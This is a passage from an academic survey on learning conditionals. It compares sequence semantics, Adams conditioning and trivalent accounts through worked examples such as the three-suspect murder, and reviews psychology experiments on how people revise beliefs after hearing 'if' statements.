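P(w₁-w₂-w₃-…) = P(w₁) · P(w₂)/(1 − P(w₁)) · P(w₃)/(1 − P(w₁) − P(w₂)) · …

Stalnaker's thesis then holds for conditionals that contain no other conditionals. The first A-world drawn determines whether A→B is true. Drawing some ¬A-worlds before it doesn't change the proportions among the A-worlds, so the first A-world is a B-world with probability P(A∧B)/P(A), which is P(B|A). In *Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities without Triviality*, Pruss proves the much more general result that any probability space can be extended to a larger one with a conditional that satisfies the thesis and several axioms for conditionals.

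The murder with three equally likely suspects shows how updating works. The cook did it in world 1, the gardener in world 2 and the butler in world 3. Let A be "the butler didn't do it", true in worlds 1 and 2, and let B be "the cook didn't do it", true in worlds 2 and 3. Given A, B is true only if the gardener did it, so A→B expresses the detective's remark, "If the butler didn't do it, the gardener did."

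| Sequence | First A-world | A→B | Before | After conditioning on A→B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | 1 | false | 1/6 | 0 |
| 1-3-2 | 1 | false | 1/6 | 0 |
| 2-1-3 | 2 | true | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 2-3-1 | 2 | true | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 3-1-2 | 1 | false | 1/6 | 0 |
| 3-2-1 | 2 | true | 1/6 | 1/3 |

A→B is true at three of the six sequences, so it has probability 1/2, which is also P(B|A). Conditioning on A→B leaves the probability of A unchanged at 2/3, because two of the three remaining sequences begin with world 2. Conditioning on the material conditional A⊃B would delete only the two sequences that begin with world 1, lowering the probability of A to 1/2.

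### The equivalence with Adams conditioning

Adams conditioning also leaves A at 2/3. This is no coincidence, as a theorem that McNamara presented in 2024 shows. Suppose someone's probability for A→B changes to k, and she applies Jeffrey conditioning to the partition {A→B, A→¬B} in the space of sequences:

Q(X) = k·P(X|A→B) + (1 − k)·P(X|A→¬B).

For every plain fact X, this gives the same result as Adams conditioning with Q(B|A) = k. Snow Zhang independently proved a more general version, which assumes abstract conditions on the meaning of "if" instead of a particular semantics.

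The drawing rule explains why the theorem is true. A→B is true at every sequence that begins with an A∧B-world, so the update multiplies the probability of each such world by k/P(B|A). By the same reasoning, it multiplies the probability of each A∧¬B-world by (1 − k)/P(¬B|A). If a sequence begins with any ¬A-world, the chance that its first A-world is a B-world is still P(B|A). So neither conditional is evidence for or against any ¬A-world, and the probabilities of these worlds stay the same. Adams conditioning makes exactly these changes. For Judy, with k = 3/4, they give the intuitive answer.

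Douven and Romeijn had already treated Adams conditioning as a case of Jeffrey conditioning, but their partition had three cells, and the hearer had to supply the unchanged probability of A. Here she supplies only k. McNamara also asks, as an objection to Bradley's rule, why learning a conditional should require such an unusual formula if conditionals have truth conditions like other sentences. The theorem provides an answer, since the formula is just Jeffrey's in the larger space.

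It is less clear that the theorem gives a new reason to keep the probability of A fixed. When A is true, A→B is true exactly when B is, so the thesis is equivalent to the claim that A→B is probabilistically independent of A. Boylan and Mandelkern (*Triviality and Tenability*) recall Stalnaker's 1974 remark that, once one sees this equivalence, it is no longer obvious why the thesis should hold in general. The urn guarantees this independence by drawing later worlds without regard to the first. Someone who doubts that Harry should keep the probability of Sue's passing fixed can equally doubt that he should extend his beliefs to sequences this way.

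### What the later worlds have in common with the first

One can restrict which sequences count. McNamara mentions dividing the worlds by a background partition, so that the worlds a conditional depends on all come from the same cell as the first world in the sequence. In *Tenability, Contextualism, and Update*, Fusco and Mandelkern (2024) connect this kind of reading with imaging. This kind of reading also solves the problem that Adams conditioning had with Sarah's belief about D, the obstacle to sitting inside the hotel.

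Suppose the later worlds in a sequence must agree with the first about D. On a dry day with D, the first rainy world is one without sundowners, so "If it rains, we cannot have sundowners" is true. On a dry day without D, it is false. The conditional is therefore true exactly when D is. Its probability is 0.1, as Stalnaker's thesis requires, because Sarah gave sundowners a 90% chance if it rains. Conditioning on it correctly makes D certain and leaves the chance of rain at 0.30. With unrestricted sequences, the probability of D on a dry day would stay at 0.1, as it did under Adams conditioning. So the thesis alone doesn't imply Adams conditioning. The equivalence theorem also requires the conditional to be independent of every fact about the worlds where A is false.

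A partition can also make the antecedent more likely. Boylan and Mandelkern describe a case in which David tosses a fair coin to choose between two urns of ten marbles each. In Urn 1, all the marbles have a spot and eight are red. In Urn 2, none has a spot and two are red. One natural answer for the probability of "If David picks a red marble, it will be spotted" is 0.8, since eight of the ten red marbles have spots. Holding the urn fixed gives another answer, 0.5, because any red marble from Urn 1 would be spotted and no red marble from Urn 2 would be.

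| What someone conditions on | New probability of red | New probability of Urn 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The material conditional | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| The conditional, with all sequences | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| The conditional, with the urn held fixed | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last row seems right if David's assistant tells you the conditional just after looking into the urn David is using. You learn which urn it is, and red becomes more likely because that urn is mostly red.

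The answer 0.5 could be criticised as the same averaging mistake as in Ciardelli and Ommundsen's case of the two boxes. Boylan and Mandelkern defend this kind of judgement with the example of a bet that a coin will land heads if Ginger flips it. If you discover that the coin has two heads, you could reasonably insist that you have won, even if Ginger never flips it. Someone who settles bets this way should price them by holding the coin fixed. This seems a good defence of the reading, but it requires giving up Stalnaker's thesis for the sentence about the marbles.

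In Bradley's *Multidimensional Possible-world Semantics for Conditionals*, the content of a sentence is a set of vectors of worlds. In the simplest case, a vector contains one world that may be actual and another that may be how things are if A is true. Bradley aims to show that a conditional can have truth conditions and still have the probability P(B|A). A weak consequence of this equation is that someone who is certain that B is false but thinks A possible should be certain that A→B is false. With ordinary worlds, and no restrictions on how meanings and beliefs may combine, this holds for everyone only if either A or A→B entails B. Vectors make it easier to see that the hearer must decide how her beliefs about the second world should depend on the first. But she can't tell from the words "if A, then B" whether to hold fixed the hotel's bookings, the urn or nothing at all.

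### Learning a second thing

Conditioning on sequences preserves Stalnaker's thesis at the start, but the thesis can fail after the next piece of evidence. In the fair die example, learning "even" gave "if low, 2" a probability of only 5/9 instead of 1. If the die landed on 2, the conditional is true. If it landed on 4 or 6, the first low number in the sequence is still equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, so the conditional has a 1/3 chance of being true. The total probability is 1/3 + (2/3)·(1/3) = 5/9.

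Boylan and Mandelkern give a more striking example. A fair coin has a 50% chance of being tossed, and you learn that somebody tossed it. "If the coin didn't land heads, nobody tossed it" should now have probability 0. Under their drawing rule, it has probability 1/3 (they write 1/4), because a sequence that begins with heads can be followed by the possibility that nobody tossed the coin.

The same feature protects the theory from Lewis's triviality proof. The proof assumes that the thesis still holds after conditioning on B, so that P(A→B|B) is 1. With the three suspects, P(A→B|B) is 3/4, because the sequence 3-1-2 makes B true and A→B false. Defenders of sequences therefore avoid triviality by accepting that the thesis fails when someone simply learns that B is true.

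Learning a conditional can have the same effect. Suppose the detective, having said "If the butler didn't do it, the gardener did", adds, "And if the gardener didn't do it, the butler did." Both remarks exclude only the cook, so the hearer should learn nothing new from the second. But the sequence 2-1-3 remains after the first remark, and the second is false in that sequence because the cook comes before the butler. The hearer therefore gives the second remark a probability of 2/3. If she conditions on it, she eliminates that sequence and the gardener's probability falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Adams conditioning would have changed nothing here, so the equivalence theorem doesn't hold for the second conditional if she keeps the old sequences.

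In one respect her answer is better than the one Adams conditioning gives. Under Adams conditioning, the gardener ends up with 2/3 if the detective makes the remarks in this order and 1/3 if he reverses them. Conditioning on sequences gives 1/2 either way.

Boylan and Mandelkern restore the thesis by letting the meaning of "if" depend on a person's evidence, E. "If A, then B" is true at a sequence of worlds if B is true at the first world where both A and E are true. Once you know that somebody tossed the coin, your "if" skips the world where nobody did. This is a form of contextualism, so it faces Ciardelli and Ommundsen's objection that what you learn in private shouldn't change what your friend said earlier.

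It also doesn't always restore the thesis when you learn a conditional. For a fair four-sided die, conditioning on "If it landed below 4, it landed below 3" gives 1 and 2 probability 3/8 each, and 4 probability 1/4. The thesis then requires "If it landed on 1 or 4, it landed on 1" to have probability 3/5, but the surviving sequences give it 9/16, even if "if" now skips world 3. Discarding the old sequences and building new ones from your new beliefs about worlds restores the thesis, but each update is then a new case of Adams conditioning, and the order of the detective's remarks matters again.

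### Khoo's rule and a reply

Justin Khoo interprets the later worlds in a sequence as a plan for learning, which represents what a person would infer if she ruled out the earlier ones. In *The Meaning of If* (2022), he holds that conditionals express dispositions to infer one thing from another instead of representing the world. The sequence 3-2-1, for example, corresponds to a disposition to suspect the gardener next if the butler turns out to be innocent.

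Khoo starts from what he calls the bounding puzzle, which consists of three plausible claims that cannot all be true:

1. Coming to believe something involves ruling out every possibility in which it is false.
2. A⊃B can be true when A→B is false.
3. Coming to accept A→B, when A∧B seems possible, is coming to believe nothing more than A⊃B.

The first two claims imply that someone who comes to believe A→B rules out some possibilities where A⊃B is true, so she comes to believe more than A⊃B.

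According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Meaning of If*, Khoo's solution is that "possibility" can mean either a world or a sequence. If it means a world, the second claim is false, because no world makes A⊃B true and A→B false. If it means a sequence, the third claim is false, because learning A→B rules out more sequences than learning A⊃B does. In the example with three suspects, conditioning on either A→B or A⊃B leaves the gardener and the butler, but only conditioning on A→B removes the sequence 3-1-2.

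Whether a person believes a conditional nevertheless depends only on her beliefs about worlds. Roughly, she is disposed to infer B from A if she has ruled out A∧¬B and still thinks A possible. So the hearer can come to believe the detective's conditional just by ruling out the cook. Ordinary conditioning on a set of sequences requires more, because it removes every sequence outside the set. Khoo's solution therefore includes a new update rule for learning conditionals, which allows violations of classical conditioning, according to *Learning conditionals* (*Inquiry*, 2024).

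The article defends classical conditioning and argues that the norms governing assertion and belief can achieve a similar effect. For example, if people should assert only what they know, the detective's hearer can infer from his remark that he knows the cook is innocent, and she can then condition on that. This explanation fits well with conditioning on the fact that the speaker sent the message, which already gives hearers a reason to consider what the speaker knows. It makes a new rule less necessary, though the hearer must still consider how the detective came to know about the cook before she can decide between the remaining suspects.

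The bounding puzzle doesn't help her decide, because it is about which possibilities someone rules out, and she can rule out the cook and no one else whether she gives the gardener 1/2 or 2/3. The link between A→B and A⊃B also doesn't extend to partial belief. In an example from Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bashir gives probability 0.7 to Alia being in Lisbon, 0.1 to Porto and 0.2 to somewhere outside Portugal. He is confident that she is in Lisbon or Porto, but he shouldn't be confident that if she isn't in Lisbon, she is in Porto, since that has a probability of only 1/3.

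The same reviewer doubts that inferential dispositions can explain the meaning of "if". These cannot simply be dispositions to believe B on coming to believe A, because you can accept "If my business partner were cheating me, I would never find out" without being disposed to believe, on learning of the cheating, that you will never find out. The reviewer suspects that we understand the relevant dispositions only because we already understand conditionals.

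### A third truth value

*Probability for Trivalent Conditionals* (Égré, Rossi and Sprenger, 2024) keeps ordinary worlds and adds a third value, "void", for worlds where the antecedent is false.

| A | B | A→B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true or false | void |

They define the probability of a sentence as

P(X) = P(X is true) / (P(X is true) + P(X is false)).

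The motivation is the familiar bet that the parties call off if A is false. Void worlds do not affect the fair price of such a bet, which depends only on the relative probabilities of the true and false worlds. For a simple conditional, the formula gives P(A∧B)/P(A), or P(B|A).

This account uses William Cooper's (1968) truth tables for compound sentences. A conditional has the same value as its consequent when its antecedent is true or void. A conjunction of a true sentence and a void one is true. If such a conjunction were void, "If the sun shines, John goes to the beach, and if it doesn't, he goes to the museum" could never be true, because one half is always void. With these tables, every compound of conditionals is equivalent to a single conditional that contains no others. This addresses the main difficulty for the suppositional view by giving a definite meaning to sentences such as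 "If it broke if it was dropped, it was fragile."

Under Égré and colleagues' update rule, a person who learns E should set her new probability for any H to P(E→H). When E and H contain no conditionals, this is ordinary conditioning. When E is A→B, the update keeps the worlds where A→B is not false, which are exactly the worlds where A⊃B is true. They prove that learning a simple conditional therefore amounts to learning the material conditional, even though the two have different truth tables and usually different probabilities. The general reason they give is that someone who still thinks A is possible is certain of A→B exactly when she is certain of A⊃B.

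The theory handles repeated updates better than sequences do. If the die landed even, then "if it landed low, it landed on 2" is equivalent to "If it landed even and low, it landed on 2", which is certain. The definition of the new probabilities also guarantees that Stalnaker's thesis holds after every update. However, the theory gives "and" an unusual meaning. Take "If the die did not land on 2 or 4, it landed on 6", which has an initial probability of 1/4. The conjunction of this with "it landed even" is true for 2, 4 and 6 and false for the odd numbers, so its probability is 1/2, twice that of the conditional alone. Goldstein and Santorio assumed in their argument against conditioning that both had probability 1/4. Égré and colleagues accept that a conjunction can be more probable than one of its parts, and they cite people's judgements about other conjunctions of conditionals as independent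 support.

In an example of Khoo's, Paul is playing poker and probably has the better hand, but if he won with the weaker one, he almost certainly cheated. The example tests the update rule directly, because on this theory the probability of "If Paul won if he had the weaker hand, he cheated" is the probability that Paul cheated, once one has learned that he won if he had the weaker hand. The rule gives the sentence a probability of about 0.25, which Khoo finds far too low. Égré and colleagues reply that people hear it as "If Paul won with the weaker hand, he cheated", which is very probable. People may hear it that way, but then they are judging a different sentence from the one the theory was supposed to explain.

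The rule also applies only when someone becomes certain of the conditional. Extending it to Judy by using Jeffrey's formula with weights on R→H and R→¬H would make her more confident of Blue even if the officer reported the even odds she already accepted. Neither conditional is false in Blue territory, so learning either one for certain raises the probability of Blue to 2/3, and any weighted average of the two updates does the same.

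### Why the theories disagree

The sequence and three-valued accounts give A→B the same probability before the update, because the thesis fixes it. But this probability doesn't determine what the conditional excludes among the worlds where A is false.

| Theory | Share of A that survives | Share of ¬A that survives | New probability of A for the three suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted sequences | P(B\|A) | P(B\|A) | 2/3 |
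| Three values, Cooper's tables | P(B\|A) | all | 1/2 |
| Three values, de Finetti's table | P(B\|A) | none | 1 |

On the sequence view, A→B is false at some sequences that begin with a ¬A-world, and conditioning removes those too. A and ¬A shrink by the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. Égré and colleagues count ¬A as void and keep all of it, so A becomes less probable. The last row uses an older table from Bruno de Finetti. It gives simple conditionals the same truth values as Cooper's table, and so the same probabilities, but it treats a void antecedent like a false one. Someone who applied the same update rule with de Finetti's table would discard every world where A is false, so learning "If the butler didn't do it, the gardener did" would convince her that the butler is innocent. Stalnaker's thesis doesn't rule out this result, although it is clearly wrong.

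An example from Edgington separates the theories further. A coin has either two heads or two tails, each with probability 1/2. Whichever kind it is, the probability that somebody flipped it is 1/2. You learn that if somebody flipped the coin, it landed heads. The probability that the coin has two heads is then 2/3 on Cooper's tables and 3/4 on unrestricted sequences. Edgington and Khoo think you should be certain that it has two heads, and sequences that hold the kind of coin fixed give this result.

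Égré and colleagues attribute this certainty to what a hearer infers about the speaker. The most natural explanation of the remark is that the speaker knows the coin has two heads, and you add that to your evidence. If she knows only that the coin didn't land tails, and admits that perhaps nobody flipped it, you should be less than certain, and 2/3 seems right provided she was equally likely to make the remark whenever the coin hadn't landed tails. Sequences that hold the coin fixed would still make you certain, so you need to know how she found out to choose between the readings.

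## How people revise beliefs on hearing a conditional

Many objections to the update rules rely on philosophers' intuitions, for the most part, about stories such as Sarah's sundowners or Judy's radio message. Van Fraassen informally polled seminar audiences as an early check on how many people share these intuitions. Psychologists have since asked ordinary participants what they believe after someone tells them that if A, then B.

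### Conditionals as testimony

*Conditionals and Testimony*, by Peter Collins, Ulrike Hahn and three colleagues, describes ten experiments. In one type of experiment, some participants read only that they were at a large car dealership. Others also read that Adam, or Adam, Barbara, Nick and Sue, had told them, "If a car on this lot is a Mercedes, then it's black." Everyone then rated, from 0 ("not at all possible") to 10 ("certain"), how likely a car on the lot was to be a Mercedes, how likely it was to be black, and how likely it was to be black given that it was a Mercedes. Each participant rated seven topics but saw only one version of the materials, so the ratings from the group that read no conditional estimate P, and those from the other groups estimate Q.

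The second kind of experiment varied the speaker's expertise, using six topics. For example, either a medical student or a professor of medicine says, "If a patient on this ward has malaria, then they'll make a good recovery."

In both kinds, the conditional raised the probability of B given A, but the average never reached certainty. The professor raised it more than the student. Four speakers had no more effect than one, perhaps because participants assumed the four had looked at the cars together. In a separate study, Collins told participants that the speakers didn't know each other and had testified independently, and several speakers then had more effect than one.

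The probabilities of the antecedent (A) and the consequent (B) didn't reliably change in these experiments, whether participants gave a single percentage or a range. However, the ranges for B given A narrowed after an expert spoke.

The antecedents and consequents in these experiments were neither very likely nor very unlikely. Collins, Hahn and colleagues then varied how likely they seemed before people heard the conditional. In one example, set at a liberal arts college, Sue says that if a student called Lisa is majoring in astrophysics, she is working late in the library. In the other version, the major is arts.

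| Probability beforehand | Effect on the antecedent | Effect on the consequent |
|---|---|---|
| Low | rises | rises |
| Middling | no reliable change | no reliable change |
| High | falls when several people say it; no reliable change when expertise varies | no reliable change |

People judge a conditional's antecedent more likely after hearing the conditional, but only if the antecedent seemed unlikely to begin with. Two of the researchers' examples suggest why. Suppose you expect a dry day and someone says, "If it rains today, then you'll get wet." You may wonder whether she has seen a forecast. Or suppose you are certain of getting a fellowship, and a friend on the selection panel says, "If you get the job, then we will be able to collaborate." The "if" is worrying because you might have expected your friend to say "when". Speakers tend to use "if" when the antecedent is a real possibility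 but not settled, so hearing it moves extreme opinions about the antecedent towards the middle.

Hearing "if" should make people think the condition is less likely only when the speaker could have said something else, such as "when". Suppose Manchester United have won nine matches in a row and someone says, "If they win the next one, that will be ten." The "if" shouldn't make listeners think a win is less likely, because nobody could yet know enough to say "when". Collins, Hahn and colleagues find this exception plausible. They don't claim that their results hold for all conditionals, and they ask for replications.

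### Whether hearers infer a connection

A hearer who learns that B is likely given A may also conclude that A makes a difference to B. Krzyżanowska, Collins and Hahn (2020), in *that P is relevant for Q*, measured this with the difference P(B|A) − P(B|¬A), which psychologists call Δp. It is positive when A raises the probability of B and zero when A is irrelevant to B. Their first experiment had 175 participants and compared no speaker, one speaker and four. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average difference was 0.02 with no speaker, 2.95 with one and 2.90 with four.

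Krzyżanowska and colleagues take the increased difference between P(B|A) and P(B|¬A) as support for the hypothesis that people who learn a conditional learn that its antecedent is positively relevant to its consequent. But the difference would also grow if hearers raised P(B|A) and left P(B|¬A) unchanged, as Adams conditioning requires. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing whether P(B|¬A) fell.

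The testimony experiments give weak evidence that hearing "If A, B" also changes the probability of B given ¬A. Suppose A starts at 0.5 and B at 0.4 whether or not A is true, and the speaker raises the probability of B given A to 0.7. Adams conditioning then raises the probability of B to 0.55, a rise of one and a half points on the scale. Participants with middling opinions showed no reliable rise in B. If A stays at 0.5 and B stays at 0.4, coherence requires the probability of B given ¬A to fall from 0.4 to 0.1. Perhaps hearers take "If it's a Mercedes, it's black" to suggest that the other cars are mostly not black. Or B may have risen by too little for the experiments to detect, or the three ratings may simply not have fit together.

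Judgements about whether a conditional is acceptable provide better evidence of a connection. Skovgaard-Olsen, Stephan and Waldmann, in *Conditionals and the Hierarchy of Causal Queries*, review studies in which P(B|A) was a good predictor of how probable or acceptable people found a conditional only when A raised the probability of B. Judgements of "If Paul pushes down the gas pedal, then the car will speed up" fit Adams' thesis. But people treat "If Paul is wearing a shirt, then his car will suddenly break down" as defective because the shirt has nothing to do with the car. They do so for such sentences even when P(B|A) is as high as it is for an acceptable conditional.

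The connection between A and B need not be causal. In experiments, Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues found that people could accept an indicative conditional but reject the matching counterfactual, and that they said one event caused the other only if they accepted both. Indicatives seem to require only that A be evidence for B. This makes Vandenburgh's rule harder to apply, because it requires the hearer to choose a new causal model from the sentence alone.

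### Learning a new conditional probability

Everyday conditionals leave it unclear how strong a claim the speaker is making. Strößner and Hahn (2024), in *Learning from conditional probabilities*, instead gave participants conditional probabilities as the new information. In one version of the task, basic probability theory determines a single correct answer, so mistakes show how well people reason with probabilities. In the other, as in the Judy Benjamin problem, the theory leaves the answer open, so people's answers show which further assumptions they make.

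Strößner and Hahn (2023) had already explored this contrast in *How Well Do Humans Learn Conditional Probabilities?*, using stories like this one. Pierre's friend Maria has gone on either a bike tour or a boat tour, each equally likely, and he has an opinion about whether she will be back for dinner, whichever she chose. He then reads tourist information and concludes that if she is on a bike tour, she will probably be back (in other versions, probably won't be). Participants rated how likely Pierre should now consider Maria's return, from −2 ("very unlikely") to 2 ("very likely"). They also rated whether he should change his mind, and in which direction.

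In the first experiment, 117 participants were told that Pierre still considers the two tours equally likely and hasn't changed his view about boat tours. With this added information, probability theory determines the answer. The 101 participants in the second experiment weren't given it. Many people failed the reading checks, so the main analysis covers only 57 participants from the first experiment and 67 from the second.

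| Pierre's opinion beforehand | What he learns about the bike tour | Rating, first experiment | Rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably back | probably back | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Probably not back | probably not back | −0.68 | −0.95 |
| Probably not back | probably back | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Probably back | probably not back | −0.04 | −0.23 |

In the first two rows, Pierre learns nothing new and should keep his opinion. In the last two, if he holds the probability of a bike tour fixed, the news offsets his old opinion about boat tours and he should end up near 0. The average ratings are close to these predictions, especially in the first experiment.

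Participants did worse when judging whether Pierre should change his mind. In the second experiment, they thought he should become somewhat more confident after reading what he already believed, which is a mistake on any theory. They also gave more weight to "probably back" than to "probably not back". This is hard to justify, because "probably not back" means the same as "probably late".

Strößner and Hahn conclude that minimising inverse relative entropy, which gives the same results as Adams conditioning here, has some psychological plausibility. They illustrate "probably" with 0.9 and "probably not" with 0.1. If Pierre moves from 0.1 to 0.9 for Maria's being back given a bike tour, Adams conditioning puts her overall chance of being back at 0.5. Minimum relative entropy would lower the probability that she took the bike from 0.5 to 0.15 and leave her chance of being back at only 0.22.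 If he instead moves from 0.9 to 0.1, it gives 0.78. If the ratings in the first two rows correspond to 0.9 and 0.1, the last two ratings in the second experiment correspond very roughly to 0.69 and 0.37. Participants therefore went past the midpoint in the direction of the news, whereas minimum relative entropy falls well short of it.

It is less certain whether participants held the probability of the antecedent fixed, because nobody asked them how likely the bike tour was after the news. Strößner and Hahn reason that the news would have had less effect on anyone who lowered that probability. This rules out a large fall, but not a rise. If participants had raised the probability of a bike tour to 0.7, perhaps because Pierre had been reading about bike tours, Maria's chance of being back would be 0.66 in one case and 0.34 in the other, close to their answers. They might also have let the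 news about bike tours affect their view of boat tours, which would violate Rigidity.

### Supposing something and learning it

Conditioning, Jeffrey conditioning and Adams conditioning all reuse a person's old conditional probabilities. In the Ramsey test, people find these probabilities by supposing that the condition is true, which raises the question of whether people who suppose something reach the same opinion as people who learn it.

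In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) tested this in three experiments with Princeton students. In each of the first two, 40 participants watched the experimenter flash through a deck of 20 cards, each with a dog or a duck on one half and a green or yellow square on the other. The participants then shuffled the deck and drew a card face down. Half of them saw one half of the card, say a dog, and estimated the probability that the other half was green. The rest saw neither half and estimated the probability of green supposing that the card showed a dog. Each of them answered the same questions as a partner in the first group.

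The learners and those who supposed gave almost identical estimates on average, but the learners were more accurate. They missed the true proportion by an average of 0.09 in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second, compared with 0.16 and 0.21 for those who supposed.

The third experiment, with 60 participants, used the 1992 American presidential election. Learners saw on a website that Bill Clinton had won (or lost) one swing state and estimated the probability that he had won (or lost) another. Their average estimate was 0.64. People who only supposed the first result gave 0.53, and a control group that heard nothing about a first state gave 0.51. Learning the first result thus had a clear effect on people's opinions about other states, while supposing it had almost none. Learners were also more accurate in this experiment. Aina, Amelio and Bruett similarly find that people treat hypothetical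 signals as less informative and so depart from Bayesian updating.

The card experiments mainly show that people who suppose make noisier estimates, since the averages agreed. Only the election experiment shows a bias in one direction, and it compared different people, so it doesn't show that anyone departed from their own earlier conditional probabilities. But it does show how a test of the rules could mislead. A psychologist who asked for the probability of a second win given a first, and then applied conditioning to the answer, would predict 0.53, while learners believe 0.64. The mismatch might arise because people imagine the first win poorly when they suppose it, rather than because they update incorrectly when they learn of it.

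### Which rules fit the data

The testimony experiments are hardest on rules that always move the antecedent in one direction.

| Rule | Predicted effect on the antecedent | Where the results agree |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the material conditional | falls | some likely antecedents |
| Minimum relative entropy | falls | some likely antecedents |
| Adams conditioning | stays the same | middling antecedents, some likely ones |
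| Raising the probability of A∧B | rises | unlikely antecedents |

Antecedents in the middle of the range are a weaker test than they seem. If a speaker raises the probability of B given A from 0.4 to 0.7, minimum relative entropy lowers the probability of A from 0.5 only to about 0.45. That is half a point on the scale, which an experiment could easily miss. The rise in the probability of unlikely antecedents is much stronger evidence, because neither of the first two rules can produce it with any choice of numbers.

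Lisa's case also counts against the three-way strategy of Eva and colleagues, which raises or lowers the probability of the antecedent depending on how likely the consequent was. Both versions of Sue's remark share a setting and a consequent, that Lisa is working late in the library, so the strategy predicts that the antecedent's probability will move in the same direction whether Sue mentions astrophysics or an arts subject. When several people made such remarks, the probability of unlikely antecedents rose and that of likely ones fell.

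Conditioning on the fact that the speaker made the remark can produce the whole pattern, given suitable assumptions about when people say "if", but that flexibility makes the fit less impressive. Collins, Hahn and colleagues built five specific models of a partly reliable speaker, and none reproduced all the results. The model that did best on the antecedent could raise or lower its probability, but always raised the probability of the consequent.

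### From what people do to what they ought to do

Eva and colleagues argue that a core of widely accepted Bayesian norms determines how a rational person updates on a conditional. If so, experiments can't refute this updating rule, just as a survey of common fallacies can't refute the probability axioms. Experiments could only provide evidence about the earlier step, in which the hearer works out what she has learned from the conditional.

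Strößner and Hahn think that where probability theory leaves the answer open, people's responses can inform the debate about how to extend Bayesian methods. Pfeifer and Douven (2014) likewise advocate combining formal epistemology with the psychology of reasoning. Günther and Trpin call the strategy of Eva and colleagues "neither very general nor always rational". They don't run experiments, but their counterexamples also depend on judgements about cases.

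Data on how people revise their beliefs are hard to ignore entirely, because some arguments about how they should revise them rest on intuitions. Eva and colleagues chose their three-way strategy to fit intuitions about Lena the scientist, and the third of Judy's desiderata is itself an intuition. Anyone who relies on such intuitions should care whether other people share them.

But agreement alone doesn't make an intuition correct, and there is a specific reason to doubt the most popular one. In *Category-based updating*, Zhao and Osherson (2014) ran two experiments on what happens when people learn that one possible outcome is excluded. People tended to leave the probabilities of salient events much the same. Suppose there are four equally likely suspects, two cooks and two gardeners, and one of the cooks turns out to have been abroad. The probability that a cook did it should fall from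 1/2 to 1/3, but someone for whom "a cook did it" is a salient category may leave it at 1/2 and transfer the suspicion to the other cook. Red territory is also a salient category, so people who keep its probability at 1/2 after the officer's message may be doing the same. If so, their answer is no evidence for Adams conditioning.

The two versions of Strößner and Hahn's task suggest that researchers could allow for such habits by giving more weight to answers to the open problems from people who get the determinate ones right. Even then, the answers would be indirect evidence. Studying speakers would be more direct, since the right conclusion about the antecedent depends on when speakers use the conditional. If people do mention rain more often on days when it is going to rain, hearers are right to become more confident of rain.
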